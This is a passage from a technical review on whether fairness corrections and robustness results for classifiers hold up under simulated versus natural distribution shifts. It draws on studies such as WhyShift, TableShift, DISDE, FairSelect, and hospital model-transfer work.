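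They used the tool to check a 2020 theorem by Blum and Stangl. The theorem applies to training data that lack some of the minority group's positive examples, as when a bank has lost the records of some minority borrowers who repaid. If the outcome is equally common in both groups and noise stays within certain limits, training with an equalized odds constraint can recover the best possible classifier for the complete data.

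The theorem assumes unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues tested it with a minority of 20% and a simple model with seven parameters. With 300 training records, the trained model made the same prediction as the best classifier for 84% of people, averaged over all amounts of missing data. This rose to 94% with 3,000 records and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 records, the constraint did more harm than good unless more than 20% of the minority's positive examples were missing. The method needed this many records partly because the task was difficult. The researchers flipped 40% of all labels at random, so even the best classifier was right only 60% of the time.

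With 30,000 records, they then broke the theorem's assumptions:

| Change | Agreement with the best classifier in the minority group |
|---|---|
| Outcome rate of 50% in the minority and 80% in the majority, with 40% of the minority's positive examples missing | 42% |
| 99% of all minority records missing | 69% |
| One of three features missing for the whole minority | 64% |

The first result is worse than a coin toss, and algebra explains why the constraint fails. With 40% of labels flipped, the best classifier's true-positive rate is:

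0.6p ÷ [0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of people in the group whom the best classifier labels positive. The rate is 60% when p is 50% and 86% when p is 80%. The best classifier therefore violates equalized odds, and a method that requires equalized odds cannot return it. The same happens when labels are noisier in one group than in the other. Setting thresholds for each group after training gave similar results when the theorem's conditions held, but could give different results otherwise.

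Akpinar and colleagues recommend using the tool mainly with synthetic data, because developers rarely know whether real records are free of bias. They also warn that their injected biases are highly simplified, so the results are hypotheses for further testing. The failure under unequal outcome rates holds more generally because it follows from the algebra.

### Wrong labels in training and testing

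A corrected model's training labels may be wrong for some groups, and the true outcome may also become more or less common later. Brown and Dai (2020), in *Label Bias, Label Shift*, tested five corrections with both problems present. In one version of label bias, some positive examples in the disadvantaged group were relabeled as negative, as when doctors miss a disease in women. In the other, some negative examples in the advantaged group were also relabeled as positive.

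Most combinations of correction method and measure were robust to both problems. There were two main exceptions on synthetic data. The version of label bias in the training data strongly affected models corrected by calibrated equalized odds, which adjusts predictions while trying to preserve calibration, but the number of labels affected made little difference. A model trained with reweighing could be fair on the true labels but look unfair when the test labels had the two-sided bias.

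The screening example shows how the second problem can arise. Suppose the model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, with a prevalence of 30%. If a fifth of the disadvantaged group's ill patients are recorded as healthy, the measured true-positive rate stays at 80%, because the remaining recorded cases are a random sample of the ill patients. But if a fifth of the advantaged group's healthy patients are recorded as ill, that group's measured true-positive rate falls to 58%. An auditor would then report a 22-point gap, even though the model's actual rates are the same in both groups. This arithmetic doesn't depend on the correction method, so it is surprising that Brown and Dai report the problem only for reweighing.

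The generally reassuring result comes from easy conditions. In the synthetic data, the average scores of positive and negative examples were three standard deviations apart, so a cutoff halfway between them classifies 93% of people correctly, and moderate label errors would hardly move that cutoff. The tests on Adult data were harder, but they used only the one-sided bias, not the version that caused both exceptions.

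### FairSelect and its glaucoma-based scenarios

In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested 12 corrections, separately and in combination, on seven types of model. They generated synthetic patients from summary statistics for a glaucoma prediction task, then made a series of datasets that each isolate one source of bias that a particular correction should fix. For example, one dataset has very few positive cases in some groups, another has wrong labels near the decision boundary, and a third has relations between features and outcome that differ by group.

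The researchers also tested the corrections on models that predicted strokes within two years, using data from real patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They developed the models on 8,777 patients from six American states and tested them on 2,383 later patients from five other states. From the first group to the second, the share of Black patients rose from 9% to 28% and the stroke rate from 7% to 15%. The researchers measured fairness gaps between groups defined by both race and sex.

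| Average change after correction | Synthetic, one correction | Synthetic, several | Stroke, one correction | Stroke, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap, percentage points | −1.8 | −3.3 | +7.2 | +16.3 |
| Demographic parity gap, percentage points | −1.5 | −2.9 | +6.1 | +15.9 |
| AUROC | −0.001 | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.048 |

On the stroke data, only 22% of runs with one correction and 26% of runs with several narrowed the equalized odds gap. Some combinations still did well, such as a random forest with reweighing and group-balanced sampling, which cut its gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 and lost little AUROC. But some of the improvement in the best of many runs is likely to be luck, so a developer should confirm the improvement on new patients.

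The large difference between the synthetic and real results has several possible causes. The real data had several biases at once and a shift between training and testing, and some of the groups were small. The decision tree's gap of 100 points before any correction means that a rate was 0% in one group and 100% in another, which normally happens only with very few patients. At least one figure also looks wrong, since Souligne and colleagues report that a correction cut the support vector machine's gap by 36 points when its original gap was 17.

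### Fairness practices on neighbouring datasets

In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ask whether a fairness practice still works if the data come from a slightly different causal process. Their program infers a causal graph from a dataset, but the data don't determine every arrow. In the Adult data, for example, the arrow between gender and occupation could point either way. The program fits equations to each version of the graph, generates records, and rejects those too far from the real ones. It then searches for two generated datasets on which a practice affects the gap in true-positive rates differently.

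Two ways of adjusting predictions after training were tested on five datasets, with three learning algorithms each. Threshold optimization, which gives groups different cutoffs, was robust in five of the 15 cases, and calibrated equalized odds was robust in two. For a logistic regression model on Adult data, threshold optimization widened the gap by 27 points on one generated dataset and narrowed it by 10 points on the other.

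A correction can count as robust in this test even if it does almost nothing. In the four robust cases that the paper names for threshold optimization, the correction changed the gap by at most three points in either direction. A failure means that the search found one bad pair of datasets, though such pairs may be rare. The researchers repeated their experiments 30 times, but one of the real datasets has only 297 patients, so the equations fitted to it are uncertain.

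Monjezi and colleagues also tested feature selection under what they call label shift, by raising the probability of the outcome for given features. This report classes it as concept shift, because P(Y|X) changes. They conclude that none of the selection methods was robust to it. However, the effect of SelectFpr, which chooses features by a statistical test, on logistic regression varied less with the shift than without it in four of six datasets. Differences between the generated datasets therefore seem to matter more than the added shift. Monjezi and colleagues did not test the two post-training corrections under this shift.

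### Whether methods rank alike across simulators

No correction did well in every test. Reweighing mostly met the limit on MIMIC-III but failed on Adult under the same grid. It also reduced the gap substantially for one type of model in the stroke study, where most corrections failed. Results were most consistent for calibrated equalized odds, which was sensitive to the type of label bias in Brown and Dai's tests and had the worse record in the causal study.

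These comparisons are rough because the studies measured different things. Brown and Dai, who measured gaps and balanced accuracy, found most corrections robust to label bias. Akpinar and colleagues, who measured agreement with the best classifier, found that an equalized odds constraint failed under label bias. These measures can give different results because a model can have equal error rates across groups and still make many avoidable mistakes.

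There is little direct evidence on whether correction methods rank the same way in different simulators. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) reports that its methods had similar relative performance on two synthetic data models. But both models had five features and the same numbers of people in each group, so this is weak evidence about simulators that differ more. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2024) points out that corrections are sensitive to random seeds and training settings, so even a comparison that treats all methods identically can favour some of them. A ranking from one simulator, with one setting per method, is therefore a poor basis for choosing a correction.

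A simulator that injects the bias a method assumes tends to favour that method. The equalized odds constraint came close to the best classifier under the conditions of the theorem. It also agreed with that classifier on more than 95% of people in most tests where one feature was missing for part of the minority, but it did worse when the groups differed in outcome rates or label noise. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) created test data in which the correlation between group and outcome was half as strong as in training, a kind of change its method is designed to handle. The method generally produced fairer results than alternatives that used reweighing. The fairness constraint that Singh and colleagues added in training worked at every size of covariate shift they simulated, but they generated the data from equations that matched their method's causal assumptions.

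Such tests are still useful, because a correction that fails on the problem it was designed for is unlikely to work elsewhere. The equalized odds constraint failed in this way with 300 records. But a comparison of methods needs scenarios that suit each method and some that suit none. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) provides one source of such scenarios, a simulator of loan applications in which users control several biases between two groups. FairSelect's datasets could also serve if researchers ran all 12 corrections on every dataset and reported the matched pairs separately.

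## Comparisons of simulated and natural shifts

Researchers can check whether results under simulated shifts carry over to natural ones by testing the same models under both. They have done this most thoroughly for image classifiers, because many trained models are public and images are easy to alter. There is less evidence for tabular data, and it points to a different problem. Simulations often change only the features, while in the main tabular study, most of the large accuracy losses under natural shifts came from changes in P(Y|X).

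### Image corruptions and new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. The classifiers identified objects from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The simulated shifts included adversarial changes to the pixels and 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog. The seven natural shifts used only unmodified images. One of them, ImageNetV2, was a new test set whose makers repeated ImageNet's procedure for collecting photographs.

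A more accurate classifier usually does better on every test set, so a simple comparison of scores would make simulated and natural results look related even if no method of improving robustness carried over. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy expected from the ordinary test score

The expected accuracy comes from a trend fitted to 78 standard models. Suppose standard models that score 80% on ordinary photographs typically score 70% on new ones, and those that score 90% typically score 80%. A model that scores 90% and 81% then has an effective robustness of one point.

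Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness between models. By contrast, the ordinary test score predicted standard models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

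These averages hide some differences between shifts. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were more closely related to results on natural shifts than other corruptions were, but training on them produced little effective robustness on new datasets. Adversarial training helped with small changes between neighbouring video frames, giving an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. But ResNet-50 models trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same models without it, because their general accuracy was much lower. The clearest success was on a dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where a model trained on two kinds of artificially altered images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

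Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures don't cover newer ones. The comparison still matters because it shows that simulating the right type of shift was not enough to predict which models would stay accurate on new photographs. The simulated and natural shifts were both mainly covariate shifts, in which the images change but keep the same labels, so a blurred dog and a newly photographed dog are both still labelled "dog".

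### Selecting corruptions that predict better

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked whether a better choice of corruptions would help predict robustness to natural shifts. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much training on one improved results on another. They then sorted the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions, and drew 1,000 random selections for each design they compared. For 21 classifiers, they correlated the loss of accuracy under each selection with the loss on five natural test sets.

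Selections of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 when they came from two categories, 0.694 from three and 0.716 from all six. Adding more corruptions from every category raised the average to 0.748. Among selections of 12 corruptions, the correlation was 0.740 when each category contributed two and 0.680 in the most uneven group.

The table compares the best design, with three corruptions from each category, with two existing benchmarks:

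| Natural test set | Balanced selections | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong) | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| ObjectNet (objects at odd angles and in varied settings) | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
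| **Average** | **0.748** | **0.702** | **0.650** |

The balanced selections were better on average but worse on ImageNetV2, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why. They compared the designs on the same five natural sets and 21 classifiers, so their results don't show how well the advantage would hold on other natural sets.

These correlations are not comparable to the much lower 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, because Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy, without subtracting the loss expected from the ordinary score. Their classifiers ranged from the small ResNet-18 to the much larger ResNeXt-101, and a weak classifier tends to lose more accuracy under most shifts, so some of the correlation may reflect the classifiers' general quality. The practical advice to use a few generators that each change something different, rather than ten that all damage fine detail,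 still seems sound.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into two parts

For tabular data, the first step is to establish which type of natural shift lowered the model's performance. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a method for this called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It compares a source population, on which developers trained the model, with a target population, on which they want to use it.

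Suppose a model's only feature is whether someone is young or old:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source population | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target population | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate in source | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate in target | 15% | 30% |

The overall error rate rises from 12% to 27%. Part of the rise comes from having more old people, and part from higher error rates at the same age. To separate them, DISDE defines a shared population made up of the kinds of people who are common in both places:

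shared frequency ∝ (source frequency × target frequency) ÷ (source frequency + target frequency)

Here the shared population is half young and half old. The calculation then moves from source to target in three steps:

1. **Change the source mix to the shared mix, keeping the source error rates.** The error rate rises from 12% to 15%. These 3 points are due to covariate shift.
2. **Keep the shared mix and switch to the target error rates.** The error rate rises to 22.5%. These 7.5 points are due to concept shift.
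3. **Change the shared mix to the target mix.** The error rate rises to 27%. The last 4.5 points are again due to covariate shift.

Concept shift therefore accounts for half of the 15-point rise. With many features, nobody can list every kind of person, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict whether a record comes from the source or the target. They give the most weight to records for which its prediction is least certain, because similar people are common in both.

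The split is partly a matter of convention. Concept shift would account for 6 of the 15 points (40%) if step 2 used the source mix, and 9 points (60%) if it used the target mix. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions changed little between several definitions of the shared population, but a share near 50% still doesn't clearly establish which shift contributed more. DISDE also can't compare outcomes for kinds of people who appear only in the target. If the model does badly on them, DISDE counts the loss as covariate shift, even if their outcomes follow a new pattern. The concept part is a net change in loss, so it can be zero when changes in P(Y|X) help the model for some people and hurt it for others.

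Cai and colleagues checked the method on census data, with models that predict whether someone has a job. In two tests, they trained on too many people aged 25 or under, then applied the model to the general population. DISDE correctly attributed the loss to covariate shift both times and distinguished the two cases. In one test, the training data had no older people, and most of the loss appeared in step 3. Collecting records of older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the other, where older people were scarce, more of the loss appeared in step 1, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

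The method needs outcomes from the target population, though fewer than it would take to train a new model, so developers can't use it for a hospital or state where they have no outcomes yet. They can still apply it to past changes to learn which type of shift their simulations should include.

### Seven shifts in WhyShift

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to natural shifts on a large scale. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets: three prediction tasks from the US census, one on taxi journeys and one on traffic accidents. They compared 22 methods, including ensembles of decision trees and methods for robust training and fairness, with 200 settings each. Most of the shifts were between places, and a few between years.

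The study also includes a simulated covariate shift. The researchers drew two samples from Californian census records. In the source sample, 80% of people were young, with 25 as the dividing age, and in the target sample the proportions were reversed. The table compares this shift with six natural ones. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy explained by a straight-line fit on source accuracy.

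| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy, points | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
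| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

The baseline model lost about the same amount of accuracy under the simulated age shift as it did in the move to Puerto Rico. Source accuracy was a good guide to target accuracy under the age shift, so choosing the model with the best ordinary test score would have worked fairly well, but it was a poor guide in Puerto Rico. A developer who tested only the age shift could therefore have estimated the accuracy loss in Puerto Rico about right and still chosen the wrong model.

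The first row has a zero because the researchers made that shift by selecting people by age, which can't change P(Y|X) when age is one of the features. The change from 2010 to 2017 is more informative, because it is natural, mostly covariate, and has nearly as high an R² as the simulated shift. This suggests that the type of shift matters more here than whether someone simulated it. But the relation between shift type and R² is loose, since the taxi data had the largest share of concept shift and still had a higher R² than four of the other natural shifts. The researchers also chose the six natural pairs to cover a wide range of concept shift, so the pairs are not a random sample.

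WhyShift also raises doubts about a common way of simulating shift with fairness datasets, which is to train on one demographic group and test on another. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this with five popular datasets, including Adult, where they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. They measured relative regret:

relative regret = (error of the source model on the target ÷ lowest possible error on the target) − 1

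If the source model has an error rate of 30% in the target population and the best model there has 20%, the relative regret is 50%. The relative regret was small for all five datasets, so the relation between features and outcome was largely the same across the groups. Such a test therefore doesn't show how a model performs when that relation changes, which caused most of the loss in performance between states.

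### How common concept shift is

Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that concept shift is the main cause of most large losses, but their published paper puts the share at 80% of 169 source-target pairs in the introduction and at 87.2% in a later passage. Both passages describe the 169 as pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, yet the paper also gives 169 as the number of all possible pairs in its main settings. No whole number of pairs out of 169 comes to 87.2%. Namkoong repeats the 80% in a later talk on the project, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*.

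The *WhyShift* project page allows a rough check because it lists, for each setting, how many pairs lost more than 5 points and which type of shift dominated. Across the 20 natural settings, concept shift dominated in 280 of 348 pairs (80%). One row must contain a mistake, since it counts 31 pairs in a setting with only 13 targets. Without that row, the share is 85%. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but "at least four in five" is a fair summary.

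The breakdown is more useful than the total:

| Natural shifts | Pairs that lost more than 5 points | Mainly concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Census tasks, between states | 283 | 255 (90%) |
| Census task, between years | 4 | 0 |
| Taxi journeys, between cities | 5 | 4 |
| Accidents, from Texas | 7 | 7 |
| Accidents, from Florida and Minnesota | 18 | 5 |

The table leaves out California, the accident setting with the faulty count, where the page lists covariate shift as the more common cause. The overall figure thus depends mostly on American states. It is weak evidence about changes over time, which a developer faces when a model stays in one place, and all four pairs of years in the benchmark show the opposite pattern.

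The figures also describe only pairs with substantial losses. In the 12 census settings that compare states, 317 of the 600 possible pairs lost 5 points or less. When a model was trained in California for the income task, only 14 of the 50 targets had losses above 5 points, and Puerto Rico was one of the 14.

The study, now called *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), had grown to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods by its August 2025 revision. Concept shift is still the most common type in it.

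### Worst-case populations and real states

WhyShift offers one of the few direct comparisons between a searched worst case and real populations. Distributionally robust optimization trains a model for the worst population within a chosen distance of the training data. The searches described earlier similarly look for the worst shift, but for a model that is already trained. In the 2025 revision, Wang and colleagues found distributionally robust methods no better than ordinary training. The type of model and its settings affected accuracy more than the set of populations that the method guarded against.

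A possible reason, from Namkoong's slides, is that the worst-case population one such method built from Californian data did not match the real target states. In another experiment, on public health insurance, training ensembles of decision trees on a worst-case population improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states but greatly reduced accuracy over the target states as a whole. Namkoong recommends choosing the set of possible shifts based on data about past shifts, not mathematical convenience. These results are also a reason to inspect what a worst-case search returns before acting on it.

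### The strong linear relation in TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) seems to contradict WhyShift. It compared 19 types of model on 15 tasks with natural shifts. The best baseline lost 1.3 points of accuracy when predicting incomes in a new region, 5.9 when predicting hospital readmission for patients from a new admission source, and 34.5 when predicting students' answers at new schools. Across all tasks and models, accuracy on source data and accuracy on target data had a correlation of 0.81, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving accuracy on source data is likely to improve accuracy under shift.

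Both results can hold because TableShift pools its tasks, whereas each R² in WhyShift comes from one task and one pair of populations. Suppose three models score 70%, 71% and 72% on the source data of a hard task, and 66%, 65% and 64% on the target data. On an easy task, they score 90%, 91% and 92% on the source data, and 86%, 85% and 84% on the target data. Within each task, the model with the best source score has the worst target score. But over all six results the correlation is 0.99, because both scores are higher on the easy task.

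A developer can therefore infer from a high pooled correlation that if models do well on a task in the setting where they were trained, they will usually do well on it elsewhere. Someone choosing between models for a single task needs the correlation within that task, which can be much weaker. The studies also select models differently. TableShift keeps the best-tuned version of each model type, while WhyShift plots results for every hyperparameter setting, including poor ones.

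The two benchmarks' findings about causes also appear to conflict. In TableShift, the loss of accuracy correlated with the change in the outcome's prevalence (0.71) but had no clear relation to measures of covariate or concept shift. Some of this correlation arises because accuracy can change with prevalence even when a model's true- and false-positive rates stay the same.

A change in how common the outcome is counts as label shift in the strict sense only if P(X|Y) stays the same. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term loosely. If people with the same features are more likely to have public insurance in one state than in another, the outcome becomes more common and P(Y|X) changes too. TableShift would record this as a large change in the outcome, while DISDE would record it as concept shift.

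Gardner and colleagues also suggest, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift may explain most of the remaining losses, since changes in the models' predictions closely followed changes in the features. This is weak evidence because a fixed model's predictions depend only on the features and would follow them even if concept shift caused the entire loss of accuracy.

TableShift gives developers good reason to simulate label shift, since it is easy to generate and accompanied many of the largest losses in accuracy. It gives them less reason to expect a technical fix, because robustness methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy mostly by lowering source accuracy, and no model consistently beat ordinary ensembles of decision trees.

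### Missing variables as a cause of concept shift

Liu, Wang and colleagues conjecture that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out so much. A photograph usually contains what someone needs to name the object in it. A census record with nine features doesn't contain everything that determines a person's income. If C is a missing variable, the relation that the model learns is an average over it:

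P(Y|X) = sum over values of C of P(Y|X, C) × P(C|X)

P(Y|X) can therefore change when C becomes more or less common, even if P(Y|X, C) is the same everywhere. Suppose that among people with a certain job and education, 60% of fluent English speakers and 20% of others have a high income. If 90% of this group is fluent in the source population and 20% in the target, the share with a high income falls from 56% to 28%. This is a large concept shift for a model without language as a feature, and adding that feature would make it a covariate shift.

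Cai and colleagues tested this idea by removing education from a model that predicted employment. They trained the model on West Virginian records, and its accuracy was 70% in that state but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. DISDE attributed much of the drop in accuracy to concept shift. When the researchers put education back and retrained the model on West Virginian records, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

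The WhyShift researchers did the same for the move from California to Puerto Rico, where they suspected that language played a part. Outcomes differed most for college graduates in business and educational jobs, which often require good language skills. When the researchers added language features and retrained on Californian records, performance in Puerto Rico improved, according to Namkoong's slides.

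The improvement does not prove that language caused the difference in incomes, because Puerto Rico also has a different economy, job market and cost of living. In California, people with limited English may earn less for several reasons, and a model that learns this will predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico, where many people speak mainly Spanish. The prediction could be right even if the local economy is the real cause. A language feature might fail in a place where incomes are low and nearly everyone speaks English.

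Other work supports the idea that extra features help. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, found that models with all the available features were more accurate, on both source and target data, than models restricted to causes of the outcome. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute this to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the outcome. A feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still carry information about such a variable. On eight TableShift tasks, an ensemble of decision trees had an average target accuracy of 69.9% with only causal features and 77.0% with all features, and the drop in accuracy between source and target shrank from 11.3 points to 8.2.

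The evidence that hidden confounders caused these particular shifts is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer hidden confounders because the features, the outcome and the relation between them all differed between populations. Different eligibility rules for food stamps could produce the same pattern. Most of their estimates of the size of concept shift also exceed the maximum possible for a yes-or-no outcome, so these estimates can't show how large the problem is.

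If a missing variable is the cause, recording it helps with testing as well as prediction, because developers can then simulate the shift by reweighting. In the language example, they would raise the share of people without fluent English from 10% to 80%. This would reduce the effective sample size to about 16% of the records, but the test would include the change that matters. Without the language column, no weights based on the recorded features could reproduce that change.

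### Recent comparisons and the lack of fairness results

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test the same models under both simulated and natural shifts. The 2026 study of counterfactual image tests described at the start comes closest, and it found that simulated and real shifts usually moved performance in the same direction. In an older example, synthetic records predicted model accuracy well for British cancer patients, though they relied on real information about those patients.

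*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) offers indirect evidence on the question. It compares XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, with TabPFN v2, a neural network released in 2025 and trained on large numbers of artificial tables. On nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift, both models were less accurate under concept shift than under covariate shift. XGBoost outperformed TabPFN v2 under both, but by less under covariate shift. The datasets for the two types of shift also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shift type.

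*Shaping the Prior* (2026) describes a generator of artificial tables in which the practice data and the test data can differ through hidden confounding, covariate shift, drift over time, or features that stop being informative. Researchers can switch each mechanism on or off separately, so they could train one model with a given simulated shift and one without it, then compare the two on natural shifts. That would be a much cleaner test of transfer than comparing models that differ in many ways.

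Comparisons that measure fairness are even rarer. Taori and colleagues note that they did not examine how datasets represent demographic groups. TableShift's main results concern accuracy. WhyShift includes fairness methods but mainly compares their accuracy, which was similar to XGBoost's. The closest evidence comes from studies with a different purpose. Income models designed for a stable positive rate did not keep it completely constant across American states, and bias corrections that narrowed gaps on synthetic patients often widened them on real stroke patients. Hospital studies report some fairness results under natural shifts, but usually without a matching simulation.

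Accuracy results can't fill this gap, because a shift may change fairness for one group and barely affect overall accuracy. In the language example, fluent English might become rarer in only one of two groups. A model without language as a feature could then have a lower true-positive rate and positive predictive value in that group alone, while the demographic parity gap stayed the same.

Simulating only demographic shift would miss this, since demographic shift can't change either rate within a group. Label shift within the group could lower the positive predictive value but not the true-positive rate. If concept shift is as common between other populations as it is between American states, tests that simulate only these two shifts will often make equalized odds look more stable than it is.

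Researchers could study this with the existing census records in WhyShift, which include sex and race. They could calculate the fairness gaps of many models in California, under simulated shifts of the Californian data, and in other states. A model that is unfair in California will probably be unfair in other states whether or not the simulation is realistic, so they would need to adjust for each model's gap in California, as effective robustness adjusts for accuracy on unshifted data.

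## Models followed to new hospitals and later years

Hospital studies often publish enough figures to judge, without a matching simulation, whether a simple generator that changes one thing at a time could have produced the same changes in fairness and accuracy, and usually it could not have.

### Several shifts at once

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a skin-condition classifier on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American cases and 12.86 on the Colombian ones.

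To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a causal graph in which age and sex affect the skin condition, and all three affect the photographs. For each variable, they then reweighted the two datasets so that its direct causes had the same distribution in both, and checked whether the variable's average still differed.

Every part of the data had shifted. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Among people of the same age and sex, three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency. The images also differed among people with the same condition, age and sex. For example, older women with one type of skin growth had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the United States.

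The age difference alone could not have caused a gap between age groups, because a demographic shift leaves the data within each group unchanged. A change in the mix of conditions could have caused one if some conditions are harder to recognise and became more common in one age group. A closer simulation would reweight the American cases by condition within each age group, then favour cases with more photographs. But the developers would have needed some Colombian records to know that these were the right changes, and reweighting could not reproduce images from an unfamiliar camera. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where developers expect to use a model.

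Their second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on patients in general units and applied it to patients in cardiac units of the same hospital. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7 points. The accuracy gap between age groups was already about 7 points in the general units, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from being at a disadvantage there to being at an advantage in the cardiac units.

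The tests found shifts in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments. With these held constant, they found no significant shift in the outcome, laboratory results or vital signs. These results suggest a covariate shift, which developers could simulate by giving more weight to heart patients in the general units. However, the tests compare only averages, and the researchers warn against treating a non-significant result as proof that nothing changed. They suspect that the reason for admission, which the model did not have, influenced all the other variables.

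They also adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups, which cut the accuracy gap in the general units from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, however, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. A simulated shift test should therefore use the adjusted model that the hospital will run, because a good result for the unadjusted one may not carry over.

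### Accuracy carried over better than fairness

Choosing the fairest model at the original hospital helps a new hospital only if that model is also among the fairest there. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from Boston and tested on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For each of 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a demographic attribute, they correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with the same models' gaps elsewhere. A fairness gap is the difference between groups in the rate of missed disease.

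AUROC in Boston predicted AUROC elsewhere well in every combination. Fairness was much less consistent, and the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five combinations, positive but below 0.5 in three, and stronger in the other eight. It reached 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, but was −0.50 for combined sex and race gaps in detecting a collapsed lung. For a collapsed lung, a developer who picked the model with the smallest combined sex and race gap in Boston would therefore tend to get one of the less fair models elsewhere.

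Label shift cannot change a fixed model's error rates, but it may have contributed because Yang and colleagues chose a new threshold for each dataset. They used the threshold with the best F1 score, which depends on how common the disease is. Collapsed lungs appeared in 3.4% of the Boston images, 0.3% of the Spanish ones and 28.4% of one American collection. If a new hospital will choose its own threshold, the simulation should also choose a new one at each severity of shift. Otherwise, the simulated error rates will stay stable while the hospital's change.

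The researchers split each new fairness gap into the old gap and the difference between the two groups' changes in performance. One model called ill patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. In a new dataset, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Developers can split the gap the same way for a simulated shift. They may find that performance fell sharply for both groups even though the gap changed little.

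Choosing the models that encoded the least demographic information gave fairer results at new sites, on average, than choosing those with the smallest fairness gap where they were developed. The reported p-value is below 10⁻⁹⁰, but the comparison covers only 42 settings, too few for a rank test to give a p-value that small. The calculation seems to have treated 1,000 resampled averages as separate observations. The selection rule is worth trying, but the p-value overstates the evidence for it.

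Sampling error is an even larger problem in intensive-care data. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) trained a separate model for each of ten American hospitals, using 1,631 patients per hospital, and tested each model on the other nine. They compared false-negative rates, the share of deaths a model failed to predict, between African American, Hispanic and Asian patients as one group and everyone else. In the middle half of the results, AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.83, and the gap in false-negative rates was between 5 and 17 percentage points. Variation in AUROC and calibration did not account for the variation in this gap, so the researchers recommend auditing fairness separately.

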